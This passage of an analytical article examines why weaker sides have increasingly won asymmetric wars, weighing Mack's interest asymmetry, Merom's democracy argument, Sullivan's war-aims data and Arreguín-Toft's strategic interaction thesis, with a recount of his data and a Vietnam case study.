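
### The record since 2005

The wars that have ended since the two lists stop do not point in one direction:

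- **Sri Lanka, 2009.** The government destroyed the Tamil Tigers after a war of more than 25 years.
- **Colombia, 2016.** The government signed a peace agreement with the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla group, which disarmed and became a political party.
- **Iraq and Syria, 2017–19.** The Islamic State lost all the territory it had held to local forces and an American-led coalition, but continued as an underground insurgency.
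- **Afghanistan, 2021.** The Taliban entered Kabul in August as the last American troops were leaving.
- **Nagorno-Karabakh, 2023.** Azerbaijan took the Armenian-held enclave in an offensive that lasted about a day, and nearly all of its Armenian population fled.
- **Syria, 2024.** Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in less than two weeks, after more than 13 years of war.

Two of these wars would have been scored differently a few years earlier. The 2005 edition of Arreguín-Toft's list counted the American war in Afghanistan as a success for the strong side. In Syria, Assad had retaken most of the large cities by 2020, and many observers thought he had won.

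Wars between states also remain risky for the stronger side. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had more than three times Ukraine's population and over four times as many active troops. Multiplying these gives a ratio of about fifteen to one, which passes Arreguín-Toft's threshold. Russia's attempt to take Kyiv and replace the Ukrainian government failed within about six weeks, and a long war between regular armies followed.

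A few famous wars cannot show a trend, since people remember the surprising ones. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth has kept a broader count of violent and nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that about a quarter of the violent campaigns since 1900 had succeeded, but only 8 percent of those since 2010. A campaign counts as a success only if it achieves its full goal, so a rebel group that settles for autonomy or seats in parliament is counted as a failure. The count also predates the Taliban's victory in 2021 and the fall of Assad.

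In *How and When Armed Conflicts End* (2010), the peace researcher Joakim Kreutz used Uppsala Conflict Data Program data for 1946 to 2005 and found that a much smaller share of conflicts ended in victory for either side after the Cold War. More of them ended in a ceasefire or a peace agreement, or because the fighting died down. A fall in rebel victories therefore does not mean that governments have gone back to winning.

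Whether the rise has continued depends on how weak-side success is defined. If success means outright victory, the rise appears to have stopped and then reversed, at least for rebels through the 2010s. If it means only that the strong side failed to win, as it does in Arreguín-Toft's count, the rise has probably levelled off at a high rate. Neither measure shows strong sides again winning four wars in five, as they did before the First World War.

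## Unequal stakes, war aims and the decision to quit

A strong side that fails in an asymmetric war usually still has soldiers and money. At the height of the Vietnam War in 1968, the American troops there were about a quarter of one percent of the American population. France eventually had 400,000 soldiers in Algeria and could have sent more. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Andrew Mack (1975) argued that both countries withdrew because they had much less at stake than their opponents.

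### How a power advantage can lead to withdrawal

Mack wrote about wars between industrial powers and nationalist movements overseas. In these wars the insurgents cannot invade the strong side's homeland, while the strong side's army already occupies theirs. His argument gets from there to the strong side's defeat in four steps:

1. The strong side is too powerful for the war to threaten its survival. The war is therefore limited for the strong side and total for the weak one.
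2. A limited war has to compete with everything else a government wants to do. In a fight for survival nobody argues about whether to spend money on weapons or welfare, but in a limited war people do.
3. If victory comes quickly, these arguments never get going. If it doesn't, deaths, taxes and conscription build up, and the government has no danger at home to justify them.
4. The quarrel over the war becomes a cost in itself, because it uses up time and support that leaders need for other things. Eventually the people who want to leave outweigh the people who want to stay.

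Arreguín-Toft calls this an interest asymmetry argument because it is about the difference in what the two sides have at stake. In his summary of Mack, political vulnerability is the likelihood that the public, or rival elites in an authoritarian state, will force leaders to stop fighting before they achieve their aims.

The weak side can win this way without winning battles, as long as it survives and keeps inflicting losses. Dead soldiers and wrecked equipment matter only if they cause political trouble for the other side's government. When the Vietnamese communists defeated the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the French forces there were only about 3 percent of the French troops in Indochina. But the defeat left the French government politically unable to send more.

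The strong side must also choose between spreading its troops out to control territory, which makes small units easy targets, and concentrating them, which leaves other areas unguarded. Sending more troops would solve both problems but increase public opposition at home, and bringing troops home to calm the public would make both problems worse.

Algeria is one of Mack's main examples. When the FLN began its revolt in 1954, François Mitterrand, then France's interior minister, said that "the only negotiation is war". The army's early repression turned the mass of Algerians against France, which the FLN had been unable to do by itself. The French government then offered small concessions, but by then the rebels wanted more. In 1957 General Massu's troops destroyed the FLN's network in Algiers, using torture on a large scale. The FLN never regained the military initiative, but the torture strengthened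 French opposition to the war. In 1962 President Charles de Gaulle, with the support of most French people, granted everything the rebels had first demanded.

Mack thought the French objected to the war mainly because of what it was doing to France, not because they had come to support the FLN's cause. The European settlers in Algeria had far more to lose, and some took up arms against the French government to prevent independence. Mack concluded that settlers who broke away and ruled on their own could be harder to defeat than a great power fighting overseas, because they would be fighting for survival. Rhodesia's white government, which declared independence from Britain in 1965, was much weaker than France but held out until 1979.

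In 1974 Mack added a prediction about two wars then in progress, Portugal's in its African colonies and Britain's in Northern Ireland. He wrote that the question in both Portugal and Britain was no longer whether to withdraw but when and how. He was right about Portugal, which had left Africa by the end of 1975. But British troops stayed on operations in Northern Ireland until 2007, and the region is still part of the United Kingdom. Mack had a good account of what happens when a strong side has little at stake, but he misjudged how much Northern Ireland mattered to Britain.

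### Three problems with the argument

Arreguín-Toft accepts that pressure at home makes strong sides quit, but he denies that a country's stakes can be inferred from its power, because strong states often act as if their survival depended on a distant war. Before the second Boer War, British leaders reasoned that the empire depended on India, India on the sea route around southern Africa, and the sea route on control of the Cape Colony, so they felt they had to resist the independence demands of two tiny inland republics. American leaders reasoned similarly about Vietnam, where they thought a defeat would lead to others and ruin their credibility as leaders of the free world. According to Arreguín-Toft, they kept the war limited because they feared a larger one would bring in China, not because they thought South Vietnam unimportant.

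The power gap also cannot explain why the United States accepted far heavier losses in some wars than in others. It had an enormous advantage in both Somalia and Vietnam, but it left Somalia within six months of a 1993 battle that killed 18 Americans, whereas about 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam.

Mack partly answered this objection by arguing that the result depended on what the war's opponents believed and how much political support they had, not on whether a government's claims about vital interests were true. A president could sincerely believe that the free world was at stake in Vietnam and still lose the argument at home. Mack also accepted that a strong side could have pressing interests even when its survival was not at risk. He thought the Soviet Union crushed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 partly because it feared losing its buffer against the West.

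These concessions make the argument more accurate but less useful. If stakes have to be judged case by case, analysts may infer them from the result and assume that whichever side gave up cared less, which would make the theory true by definition. Mack's idea works best as a claim about limits. A country that can withdraw without being conquered will usually do so if the war harms it enough, but how much harm that takes cannot be predicted from the country's power.

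Political vulnerability also takes time to make a strong side quit, and Mack's argument does not explain why some wars last long enough for that to happen. Mack's own answer was guerrilla warfare, but Arreguín-Toft replies that weak sides do not always fight as guerrillas and that strong sides have beaten some guerrillas quickly. This is more a gap in Mack's theory than an error, since Mack said that he took the insurgents' survival as given and asked only how it led to victory. Arreguín-Toft fills the gap by arguing that wars last longer when the two sides use opposite strategies, then relies on political vulnerability to explain why the strong side gives up.

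A more serious difficulty is that long wars did not always favor the weak side. Arreguín-Toft's appendix lists 20 wars that began before 1900 and lasted at least five years. The strong side won 18 of them (90 percent), compared with 73 of the 90 shorter wars (81 percent). Mack's description of colonial resistance as "crushed with speedy efficiency" does not fit these long wars. Some of them took place on frontiers where settlers had a lot at stake, as in New Zealand and the American West. But Spain fought for ten years in Cuba (1868–78) and the Dutch for five in Java (1825–30), both far from home, and neither withdrew.

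Arreguín-Toft's third objection is that outcomes changed over time. If a large power gap causes low stakes, and low stakes cause defeat, wars with the same power gap should have turned out the same way in 1870 and 1970. Mack can't easily answer this, because he wrote that the potential for division at home exists in any historical period.

Lyall and Wilson's data support the same conclusion. Foreign occupiers show no sign of doing worse than home governments before 1918, but do clearly worse afterwards. Lyall and Wilson use occupation as a rough measure of nationalist feeling. The later result also fits Mack's argument, since occupiers can go home, unlike most governments fighting in their own country. But occupiers could also go home in the nineteenth century, so that option alone does not explain the change.

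The best defense of Mack is that unequal stakes hurt the strong side only in combination with another factor, and that this factor became more common. Ordinary people may have gained more influence over decisions about war, governments may have come to value colonies less, or weak sides may have become better at surviving. Any of these changes could make the same power gap more dangerous for the strong side. But the change would then explain the rise in weaker-side victories, and unequal stakes would be a constant condition that allowed it.

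### Whether democracies lose more often

The public's growing political influence is the most obvious candidate explanation. In *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), the political scientist Gil Merom argued that democracies fail against insurgents because their educated middle classes reject both ways to win. An army can hunt insurgents carefully on foot, which gets more of its own soldiers killed. Or it can protect its soldiers by using heavy firepower, collective punishment and torture, which kills and injures more civilians. Part of the public objects to the military casualties and part to the brutality, and reducing one tends to increase the other.

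Merom thought three conditions had to hold for this to force a withdrawal. The state had to depend on society for soldiers, much of educated opinion had to disagree with the government about what the war justified, and the people who disagreed had to have real influence over policy. France met all three conditions in Algeria. Conscripts did much of the fighting, intellectuals and newspapers publicized the torture, and voters could replace the government.

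Mack thought people were readier to question an army's methods when their own survival was not at stake. He noted that the British public did not protest against the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, while the bombing and napalm in Vietnam caused an outcry. He did not think this was because Americans were more humane than the British.

Merom's main cases were France in Algeria and Israel in Lebanon, two democracies that withdrew. Cases like these can show how a democracy loses, but not that it loses more often than a dictatorship would. Lyall's *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (2010) criticized most earlier research for studying only democracies. Lyall used matching, which compares democracies' wars with dictatorships' wars that were similar in other measured respects. Across insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, he found no link between democracy and either the outcome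 or the length of the war.

The earlier study by Lyall and Wilson supports Merom's argument slightly more. They scored each government on a 21-point scale from fully autocratic to fully democratic. The score has no statistically significant link with outcomes for 1800–2005, but it does for 1945–2005. In that later period, a government ten points more democratic had about 40 percent lower odds of a better result, such as a win instead of a draw. A similar effect appears for 1918–2005 when they adjust for countries with unusually good or bad records.

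The effect disappears, however, when the measure is simply whether the government was a stable democracy. On the scale, a move from harsh dictatorship to a half-open regime counts as much as a move from there to full democracy, so half-open regimes may account for the poor results. Lyall and Wilson also doubt that Merom's causes can explain an effect that appears mainly after 1945, since educated middle classes existed before then.

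Britain's record also fits poorly with Merom's argument. Britain fought 43 of the 286 insurgencies, more than any other country. If a win scores 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0, Britain averaged 1.51 and all other governments averaged 1.21. Many of these wars took place before most British adults could vote, so they are only weak evidence about full democracy. But an elected parliament and newspapers did not stop Britain from winning.

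In *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight* (2013), Anna Getmansky found that insurgencies are less likely to start under institutions associated with providing public goods. Democracies may therefore be left with the harder rebellions, which would make their record look worse than their ability. Once she accounted for which governments face insurgencies, domestic political institutions had no effect on who won. Constraints on leaders affected neither the outbreak nor the outcome of insurgencies.

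Getmansky's explanation fits rebellions at home better than wars abroad, because good government in Washington could not have prevented an uprising in South Vietnam. The large datasets mix the two kinds of war, so Merom could still be right about democracies that fight overseas, but there are too few such wars to be sure.

Mack's account also depends on wars lasting a long time, so it matters whether democracies fight longer ones. In a conference paper on civil wars, the political scientist Shale Horowitz reports that research findings are mixed. The two most common are that authoritarian governments fight shorter wars and that the type of government makes no difference to how long wars last.

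Dictatorships can be politically vulnerable too. Portugal's rulers did not tolerate public opposition to their wars in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau, but the wars still caused disputes within the ruling elite, and in April 1974 army officers overthrew the government. No election defeat forced the Soviet Union to leave Afghanistan in 1989. Mack had expected that dictatorships could be vulnerable, because he thought the low stakes gave people a reason to oppose a war and an open political system made it easier for them to do so.

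Stable democracies show little sign of losing more often than similar dictatorships, so the spread of democracy is a poor explanation for why weaker sides have won more often. Democracy may still affect who pushes a government to quit and how visibly they do it.

### Aims that force alone can achieve

The strong side's aims may matter as much as its stakes. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan classifies these aims by how much cooperation they need from the enemy. A strong army can seize territory or remove a government by brute force, because it needs no one's agreement once it has destroyed or driven off the defenders. But if a great power wants a foreign government to change its policy, or a population to accept a ruler, the people on the other side have to keep choosing to obey.

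The American campaign against North Vietnam had an aim of this second sort. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, said in 1966 that the United States wanted Hanoi to stop supporting the war in the South and did not want to destroy or overthrow the North Vietnamese government. American bombing could make that support more expensive, but only Hanoi could end it.

Sullivan's explanation for failure starts with what leaders can know before a war. A strong state can compare the two armies and reasonably estimate what it would take to capture a city, but it is much harder to estimate how much suffering the other side will bear before it gives in. Strong states are therefore more likely to underestimate what it will take to make an opponent comply, and to start wars they would have avoided had they known.

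To test such ideas, Sullivan and Michael Koch collected data on interventions by the United States, Britain, France, China and the Soviet Union or Russia since the Second World War. Their list includes operations with at least 500 troops, and they compared each result with the government's original political aim. *World Politics Review's Under the Influence*, a commentary on the study, puts the number of interventions at 126.

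In an earlier study, Sullivan found that these powers failed to achieve their objectives in 39 percent of their military operations, according to the University of Georgia, where she then worked. The failure rate on Arreguín-Toft's list since 1950 is higher, at 52 percent, but his list excludes conflicts with few battle deaths and so omits quick successes such as the American invasion of Grenada in 1983.

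The Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, a profile that summarizes her work, gives separate results for the two kinds of aim:

| Main aim | Average length | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Achievable by brute force | 15 months | 75% |
| Dependent on the target's compliance | 36 months | Under 50% |

The gap is large, and it helps explain wars that looked like victories at first. American forces and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001. The United States then spent almost 20 years trying and failing to sustain a government that enough Afghans would support and defend. In Iraq, the quick capture of Baghdad in 2003 led to a similar struggle to gain Iraqis' compliance.

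The Correlates of War lists count Iraq as two wars. In Sullivan's terms, one was a brute-force success and the other was an attempt to win compliance. A researcher who counts Iraq as one intervention has to decide which aim was the main one.

Governments also don't choose their aims at random. They may be more willing to remove a regime when it is already weak, and to settle for changing its behavior when removing it would require too great a sacrifice. Some of the difference between 75 percent and under 50 percent could therefore come from the choice of targets. Sullivan's numbers show that compliance aims are associated with failure, but not that a strong side could raise its chances by the full difference just by choosing another aim.

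Sullivan's findings do not rule out Mack's explanation. Wars for compliance last more than twice as long on average, which gives opposition at home more time to grow. The two accounts fit together if the strong side gets into a long war because it is unsure how much the enemy will endure, then leaves because its own stakes are low. Sullivan also offers a reason why a strong side with the same stakes might win one war and lose another.

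### Whether a change in aims explains the rise

If strong sides once fought mostly to take territory and now fight mostly for compliance, their success rate would fall even if their chances with each kind of aim stayed the same. Sullivan's figures give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. The table assumes that strong sides succeed in 75 percent of brute-force wars and 45 percent of compliance wars in every period.

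| Share of wars with brute-force aims | Overall success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 75% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 0% | 45% |

On Arreguín-Toft's list, the strong side's success rate fell from 80 percent before 1918 to 49 percent from 1945. If the share of brute-force wars had dropped from 80 to 50 percent, the success rate would have fallen by only 9 points, less than a third of that decline. Most of the decline could be reproduced only if strong sides had switched almost completely from brute-force aims to the other kind, and even then the calculated rate for the earlier period would be below 80 percent. This is only a rough check because her data cover different conflicts from his, but it suggests that a change in aims could explain part of the rise in weak-side wins, though probably not all of it.

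War aims probably changed. Lyall and Wilson cite research by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal showing that states became much less likely to be eliminated by force after 1945, as norms against conquest and annexation took hold. A great power that will not annex its opponent usually has to leave a local government in place and hope that it cooperates.

But governments' success rate also fell by half or more among the insurgencies that Lyall and Wilson studied, where the basic aim changed much less. Governments fighting guerrillas in 1860 and in 1960 wanted to end the rebellion and keep their authority, which required people to obey them.

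Some nineteenth-century governments avoided the need to win a population's obedience by removing the population. The United States removed most of the Seminoles from Florida, and Russia drove most of the Circassians out of the Caucasus in the 1860s. The flight of the Armenians from Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023 likewise meant that Azerbaijan did not have to win the obedience of hostile inhabitants. A strong side willing to empty a territory can achieve by force what would otherwise depend on the inhabitants' compliance. If strong sides have become less willing to do this, as Merom argues democracies have, more of their wars now depend on what the surviving population decides to do.

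## Direct and indirect strategies

Unequal stakes can wear down the strong side only if the war lasts, and most asymmetric wars are short. Of the 173 wars whose strategies Arreguín-Toft classified for his 2005 book, 97 ended within about a year. He argues, in what he calls the strategic interaction thesis, that the length and result of a war depend on how the two sides' strategies interact. A weak side that fights the same kind of war as its opponent usually loses quickly, but one that fights a different kind may survive until the strong side gives up.

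### Four strategies

A strategy, in this theory, is a plan for using armed forces to reach a military or political goal. Direct strategies aim to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and so its capacity to fight. Indirect strategies aim to destroy its will to fight. Arreguín-Toft gives each side one of each:

- Direct attack (strong side): capturing or destroying the enemy's forces in order to take what they defend, such as a capital city.
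- Barbarism (strong side): systematically harming civilians and prisoners, for example through murder, torture, concentration camps or the bombing of targets with no military value.
- Direct defense (weak side): using armed forces to stop the attacker from taking territory, people or resources.
- Guerrilla warfare (weak side): organizing part of society to impose costs on the enemy with forces that avoid open battle. The costs include soldiers, supplies and peace of mind, but the most important one is time.

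A strategy is direct if it targets the enemy's armed forces, however devious the maneuver. In a blitzkrieg, tanks break through one narrow stretch of the enemy's line and race into the rear to cut off its army. This counts as direct because the target is the army. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor counts as direct defense because it was meant to cripple the American fleet before the fleet could be used against Japan.

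Barbarism fits the scheme less neatly because it can target either will or capacity. When an army shoots villagers after an ambush to frighten others out of helping the guerrillas, it is attacking will. Forcing farmers into camps attacks capacity, because it takes away the guerrillas' food and information whether or not anyone is frightened.

A strong side can also use gentler indirect strategies, such as offering amnesties and reforms or trying to win over the population. Arreguín-Toft mentions these in the book but leaves them out of his four types. His data therefore compare armies that fought directly with armies that brutalized civilians, and can't show how well patient policing or political reform works.

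### What guerrillas depend on

Besides a refuge and civilian support, guerrilla warfare needs an enemy that shows restraint. Guerrillas can't defend fixed places, so when they leave on operations, the enemy can attack their farms, families and towns. If the enemy is willing to destroy these, or came to destroy them, guerrilla warfare can bring a people more losses than they can bear.

In March 1900, during the Boer War of 1899–1902, the British captured Bloemfontein, the capital of the Orange Free State. The surviving Boer commanders then met to decide whether to surrender and were closely divided. According to Arreguín-Toft, their faith in British decency persuaded them to fight on as guerrillas. But the British burned farms and moved civilians into concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died.

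Some weak sides choose not to fight a guerrilla war even when they have the terrain and popular support for one. France had both when it considered guerrilla warfare after its defeat by Prussia at Sedan in 1870, but it surrendered when it was about to lose Paris.

### Four pairings

Mao Zedong, who led the Chinese communists to power in 1949, warned that poorly armed forces always lose when they fight modern ones on the modern side's terms. Arreguín-Toft extends this into a prediction for each combination of strategies:

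| Strong side | Weak side | Expected winner | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct attack | Direct defense | Strong side, quickly | Nothing blunts its advantage in material power |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla warfare | Weak side, slowly | The army can't bring the guerrillas to battle, and it kills civilians while trying |
| Barbarism | Direct defense | Weak side, slowly | Bombing and blockade take time and tend to harden resistance |
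| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Strong side | It destroys the shelter and civilian support that guerrillas need |

When two regular armies fight, both sides mostly agree on what counts as defeat, so the war usually ends once one army is shattered or a capital falls. Guerrillas accept the loss of towns and territory in exchange for time, so capturing those places does not decide the war.

Bombing a country that defends itself with a regular army is meant to make its people or leaders give in while their forces are still intact. Germany tried this against London in 1940–41, but British resolve stiffened. In his book, Arreguín-Toft concedes that bombing could also turn frightened citizens against their own government. He expects the strong side to lose mainly because such campaigns are slow and tend to become more brutal.

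His example of brutality defeating guerrillas is Russia's war against the Murids of the Caucasus. Chechen fighters would strike a Russian column and vanish into the beech forests before it could respond. The Russians almost deforested Chechnya so that they could bring up heavy artillery and destroy the mountain strongholds. Resistance soon collapsed. The war took 29 years, which makes it an awkward example of a pairing that should favor the strong side. He also lists it among the wars in which conciliation affected the outcome.

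Delay hurts the strong side because a huge advantage in power leads people to expect a quick victory, a factor that Mack's argument about stakes leaves out. When victory doesn't come quickly, leaders have to escalate, which makes the war more expensive, or look incompetent. They may also turn to brutality to spare their own soldiers, and then risk a scandal at home or intervention from abroad. The political vulnerability that Mack described then makes it harder for them to keep fighting.

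### The test

To test the thesis, Arreguín-Toft read the history of each war on his list and classified both sides' strategies. He called a war "same-approach" if both sides fought directly or both fought indirectly, and "opposite-approach" if one side fought directly and the other indirectly.

Strong sides won 76 percent of the same-approach wars, and weak sides won 63 percent of the opposite-approach wars. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. But the 63 percent figure comes from only 22 wars, and stalemates count as wins for the weak side throughout the data.

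The lengths of the wars also fit, averaging 2.69 years for same-approach wars and 4.86 for opposite-approach wars. (The book prints 1.57 and 2.27 years, but these are averages of category codes, where 1 means up to a year, 2 means two to five years, and so on.) Arreguín-Toft's breakdown by category is more informative than the averages. About 62 percent of same-approach wars ended within a year or so, compared with about 18 percent (4 of 22) of opposite-approach wars.

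### Tanks in Europe, guerrillas in Asia

The share of wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches, one direct and one indirect, rose from 5.9 percent in 1800–49 to 10.1 percent in 1850–99, 16.1 percent in 1900–49 and 22.2 percent in 1950–98. If opposite approaches favor the weaker side, this rise could explain why weaker sides started winning more often.

Arreguín-Toft proposes that governments and rebels copied whatever had won the last big war near them. He draws on the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who argued that competition makes states imitate each other's successes. In Europe, the Second World War seemed to show that fast armored forces win. The United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union built armies of that kind, mainly to fight each other in central Europe. In Asia, the model was Mao's long guerrilla struggle and eventual conquest of China. Arreguín-Toft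 names six movements that copied it: the Vietminh in French Indochina, the Huks in the Philippines, the Malayan communists, the Algerian rebels, the Cuban insurgents and, to a large extent, the Afghan mujahideen. An army equipped and trained for tank battles can't easily switch to fighting guerrillas, so armies built on the European model repeatedly fought guerrillas who followed Mao's with the wrong equipment and training.

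His own data give this explanation little support. The appendix to the 2001 article classifies only one of those six wars, the Cuban one, as opposite-approach. The other five are classified as same-approach, presumably because the strong side also used indirect methods against the guerrillas. The strong side won two of them (Malaya and the Philippines) and failed in the other three.

German tanks and Mao's victory also came too late to explain the five opposite-approach wars in the 1900–49 group. Those wars, in South West Africa, East Africa, Arabia, Ireland and Nicaragua, all began before 1930, and the share of opposite-approach wars had nearly tripled by then.

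### How much of the rise this explains

Even if the copying story is wrong, a growing share of opposite-approach wars could still have driven the rise in weak-side victories. Arreguín-Toft did not publish the figures needed to check this, but his 2001 appendix gives the outcome and type of pairing for 169 wars. Regrouping them by the year they began gives this result:

| Wars that began in | Same-approach wars the strong side did not win | Opposite-approach wars the strong side did not win | Opposite-approach share of wars |
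| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1800–1849 | 2 of 30 (7%) | 2 of 2 | 6% |
| 1850–1899 | 11 of 62 (18%) | 3 of 7 | 10% |
| 1900–1949 | 10 of 25 (40%) | 2 of 5 | 17% |
| 1950–1998 | 12 of 30 (40%) | 7 of 8 | 21% |
| All periods | 35 of 147 (24%) | 14 of 22 (64%) | 13% |

The totals match the published 76 and 63 percent, so the recount is using the same classifications as the article. (The shares in the last column differ slightly from his because he seems to have grouped a few wars differently.)

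Among these wars, the strong side's failure rate rose 37.5 percentage points, from 12.5 percent in the first half-century to 50 percent in the last. The changing mix of same-approach and opposite-approach wars accounts for about 6 of those points. If strong sides had always failed in 24 percent of same-approach wars and 64 percent of opposite-approach wars, the overall failure rate would have risen from about 26 percent to about 32 percent.

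Most of the rise therefore happened among same-approach wars, which strong sides are expected to win. Excluding opposite-approach wars barely flattens the trend, and the failure rate still rises from 7 to 40 percent.

Since 1950, the strong side has failed to win 12 wars in which both sides used the same approach, although strategic interaction theory predicts a strong-side victory in all of them. Six were wars between states, such as Korea and the Six-Day War, in which the weak side's regular army held its own or won. The other six were wars against rebels in Algeria, Cyprus, Vietnam, Eritrea, Afghanistan and Chechnya.

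Some of these classifications are doubtful, and Vietnam is the clearest case. In a footnote to the 2001 article, Arreguín-Toft says he coded it as opposite-approach because a direct American campaign against guerrillas decided the war, but the article's appendix lists it as same-approach. In the 2005 book, he changed the appendix entry to opposite-approach, but the published percentages are still based on 22 opposite-approach wars, one fewer than the new appendix lists. He left Algeria, Soviet Afghanistan and the first Chechen war as same-approach.

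Moving Vietnam raises the contribution of the changed mix from about 6 points to 7. Moving Algeria, Afghanistan and Chechnya as well raises it to about 12, or a third of the rise. This selection favors the thesis, since the strong side failed in all four wars. Adding two guerrilla wars that governments won, against the Huks and against the Mau Mau in Kenya, only raises the contribution to about 13.

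Some opposite-approach wars could also be uncounted, because the appendix gives no strategies for 27 wars. These include four colonial wars that European powers failed to win after 1950, in Tunisia, Morocco, Cameroon and Angola. If all four were opposite-approach, the changed mix would explain about 10 points of a 42-point rise.

Arreguín-Toft partly saw this. In a note in the book, he observes that strong sides' failures after 1950 grew faster than opposite-approach wars did, and he suggests that nationalism, norms against colonialism, freer trade and superpower interference explain some of the trend. He still calls strategic interaction the most important cause. His data support that claim much better as an explanation of which wars the weak side wins than of why it wins more of them than it used to.

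MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, goes further and argues that changes in strategy and the makeup of armies did not cause the decline in counterinsurgency victories. In his view, nineteenth-century colonial governments had time, money and political support that their successors lacked. Without these advantages, the same pairing of strategies would turn out differently in 1950 than in 1850, which is the pattern in the recount.

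### Vietnam as four wars

Arreguín-Toft chose Vietnam as his main case study in the article because it was the best case for Mack's rival explanation. He divides the American war of 1965–73 into four overlapping contests.

The United States bombed North Vietnam from March 1965 until just before the presidential election of November 1968. The campaign, called Rolling Thunder, was meant to inflict enough pain to make Hanoi stop supporting the war in the South. North Vietnam defended itself directly, with fighter aircraft, radar and anti-aircraft missiles. Robert McNamara's own reports concluded that the destroyed targets had no military value. The North Vietnamese hated the bombing but never considered changing their aims because of it, and Washington eventually abandoned it.

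In Vietnam, American troops fought regular North Vietnamese and Viet Cong units in pitched battles, such as the one in the Ia Drang valley in late 1965, and won overwhelmingly. Hanoi studied the defeats. Its soldiers learned to get so close to American troops that the Americans could not call in artillery or aircraft without hitting their own men, and Hanoi moved more of its resources into the guerrilla war.

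The US Army fought the guerrillas with search-and-destroy missions, in which regular units tried to find and destroy concentrations of Viet Cong. The army relied on artillery and air strikes, which killed and injured many civilians and steadily turned villagers against it. Arreguín-Toft counts this contest as an American defeat.

In the far north of South Vietnam, the US Marines instead joined forces with local villagers, secured one village, and patrolled outwards until their area met the next one. This worked militarily and stayed within the laws of war, but it was slow. It also clearly showed that the South Vietnamese government could not protect its own people.

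In the last contest, the United States used harsher methods against the same guerrillas. The Strategic Hamlets program forced villagers to move into fortified settlements, where corrupt officials often stole the money and supplies meant for them. Many of the villagers came to support the Viet Cong. The Phoenix program used intelligence to find Viet Cong leaders and capture or kill them. Nguyen Co Thach, later Vietnam's foreign minister, admitted that it had wiped out many communist bases in the South. Arreguín-Toft scores this contest as an American victory because of the damage Phoenix did.

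All four results fit his predictions. The United States won where the two sides used the same approach and lost where they used opposite ones. In his account, American forces had beaten their opponents militarily by 1969, but by then the war had lasted so long that the public no longer supported it. Hanoi cut back its operations and waited for the Americans to leave.

The case is less clear-cut than this suggests. Strategic Hamlets had collapsed by early 1964, a year before the period he is describing. Phoenix began only in 1967, and Hanoi was already planning the Tet Offensive of January 1968 by that summer, so Phoenix can't have done much to bring it about, though he suggests it may have. There is better evidence that Phoenix hurt the Viet Cong than that it changed the course of the war.

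Splitting the war up does help explain changes in strategy that a single label hides. North Vietnam had a regular army and a guerrilla force, and could shift its effort from one to the other when it was losing. The US Army had trained for a land war in Europe and found it much harder to change.

### Problems with the classifications

Vietnam was unusual in having so many pairings of opposing strategies at once. In 134 of the 173 wars, both sides kept the same strategies throughout. In 29, the strategies changed during the war, and in 10, several pairings went on at the same time.

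When strategies changed during a war, Arreguín-Toft classified the whole war by the last pairing. The second Boer War counts as a same-approach victory for Britain because it ended with British camps and farm burning against Boer guerrillas. He argues that this rule makes the test harder for his thesis. Strong sides have more resources to recover from a mistake, so the rule hides their early failures.

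The link between opposite strategies and weak-side victories is stronger when each phase of a war is scored separately. Weak sides won 23 percent of phases in which both sides used the same approach, direct or indirect, and 78 percent of phases in which the two sides used opposite approaches. But armies tend to change strategy when they are losing, so a phase can end because the strategy is failing, and it then counts as a defeat for that strategy almost by definition.

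The rule for bombing has a similar flaw. Arreguín-Toft codes a strategic bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker keeps accepting civilian deaths after damage assessments cast doubt on whether the bombing works. A campaign that succeeded quickly would never meet this condition. Rolling Thunder failed on any reasonable view, but its failure helped get it coded as barbarism, which was supposed to predict failure.

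Hindsight can also affect less obvious cases. Rebels who held out for ten years may be easier to describe as skilled guerrillas than rebels who lost in six months. Arreguín-Toft does not report whether a second person, unaware of the outcomes, classified the wars the same way.

Sides also don't pick strategies at random. Souva points out that the choice probably depends on geography, technology, the type of government and the leader. Mountains, for example, help guerrillas hide, but they also make a country hard to conquer whatever its defenders do. A popular movement can find recruits for a guerrilla war and may also be more likely to win anyway. The published test simply compares two groups of wars and doesn't adjust for any of these factors.

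Arreguín-Toft tested one alternative explanation, outside support. When the weak side got no help from abroad, it still won 9 of the 16 wars (56 percent) in which the two sides used opposite approaches. This is reassuring, but 16 wars is too few for a strong test.

He also treats every war above his threshold as equally asymmetric, although the stronger side's advantage might be ten to one in one war and several hundred to one in another. The size of the advantage could matter a good deal. Aronson, Huth and colleagues (2015) argue, against the prevailing view, that military capability helps to explain who wins wars inside states as well as wars between them. The simple comparison would understate how much guerrilla warfare helps weak sides if they tend to choose it when the gap is especially large, and overstate it if they tend to choose it when they already have some strength.

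Later researchers have moved away from giving each government one label. The *STAC Codebook and updated Bibliography September 2019* (2019), which describes a dataset on how governments respond to rebels, tells coders to judge how much a government emphasized each tactic relative to its others. A government can then score high on both force and reform, as many do. This describes a counterinsurgency better than a choice between two approaches, though the scores still depend on the coders' judgment.

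### Wars fought since the theory appeared

Wars fought after the theory was proposed are a fairer test of it, because nobody could have designed it to explain them. The war in Afghanistan fits the theory well. In 2001 the Taliban tried to hold cities and front lines against American air power and America's Afghan allies, and quickly lost. They then turned to guerrilla warfare, with refuges in Pakistan, and outlasted the Americans.

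According to the publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft (2005), the theory explains the quick American victory in Afghanistan. In the book's more cautious last chapter, Arreguín-Toft warned that relying on overwhelming force without political and economic support would turn Afghanistan and Iraq into costly quagmires.

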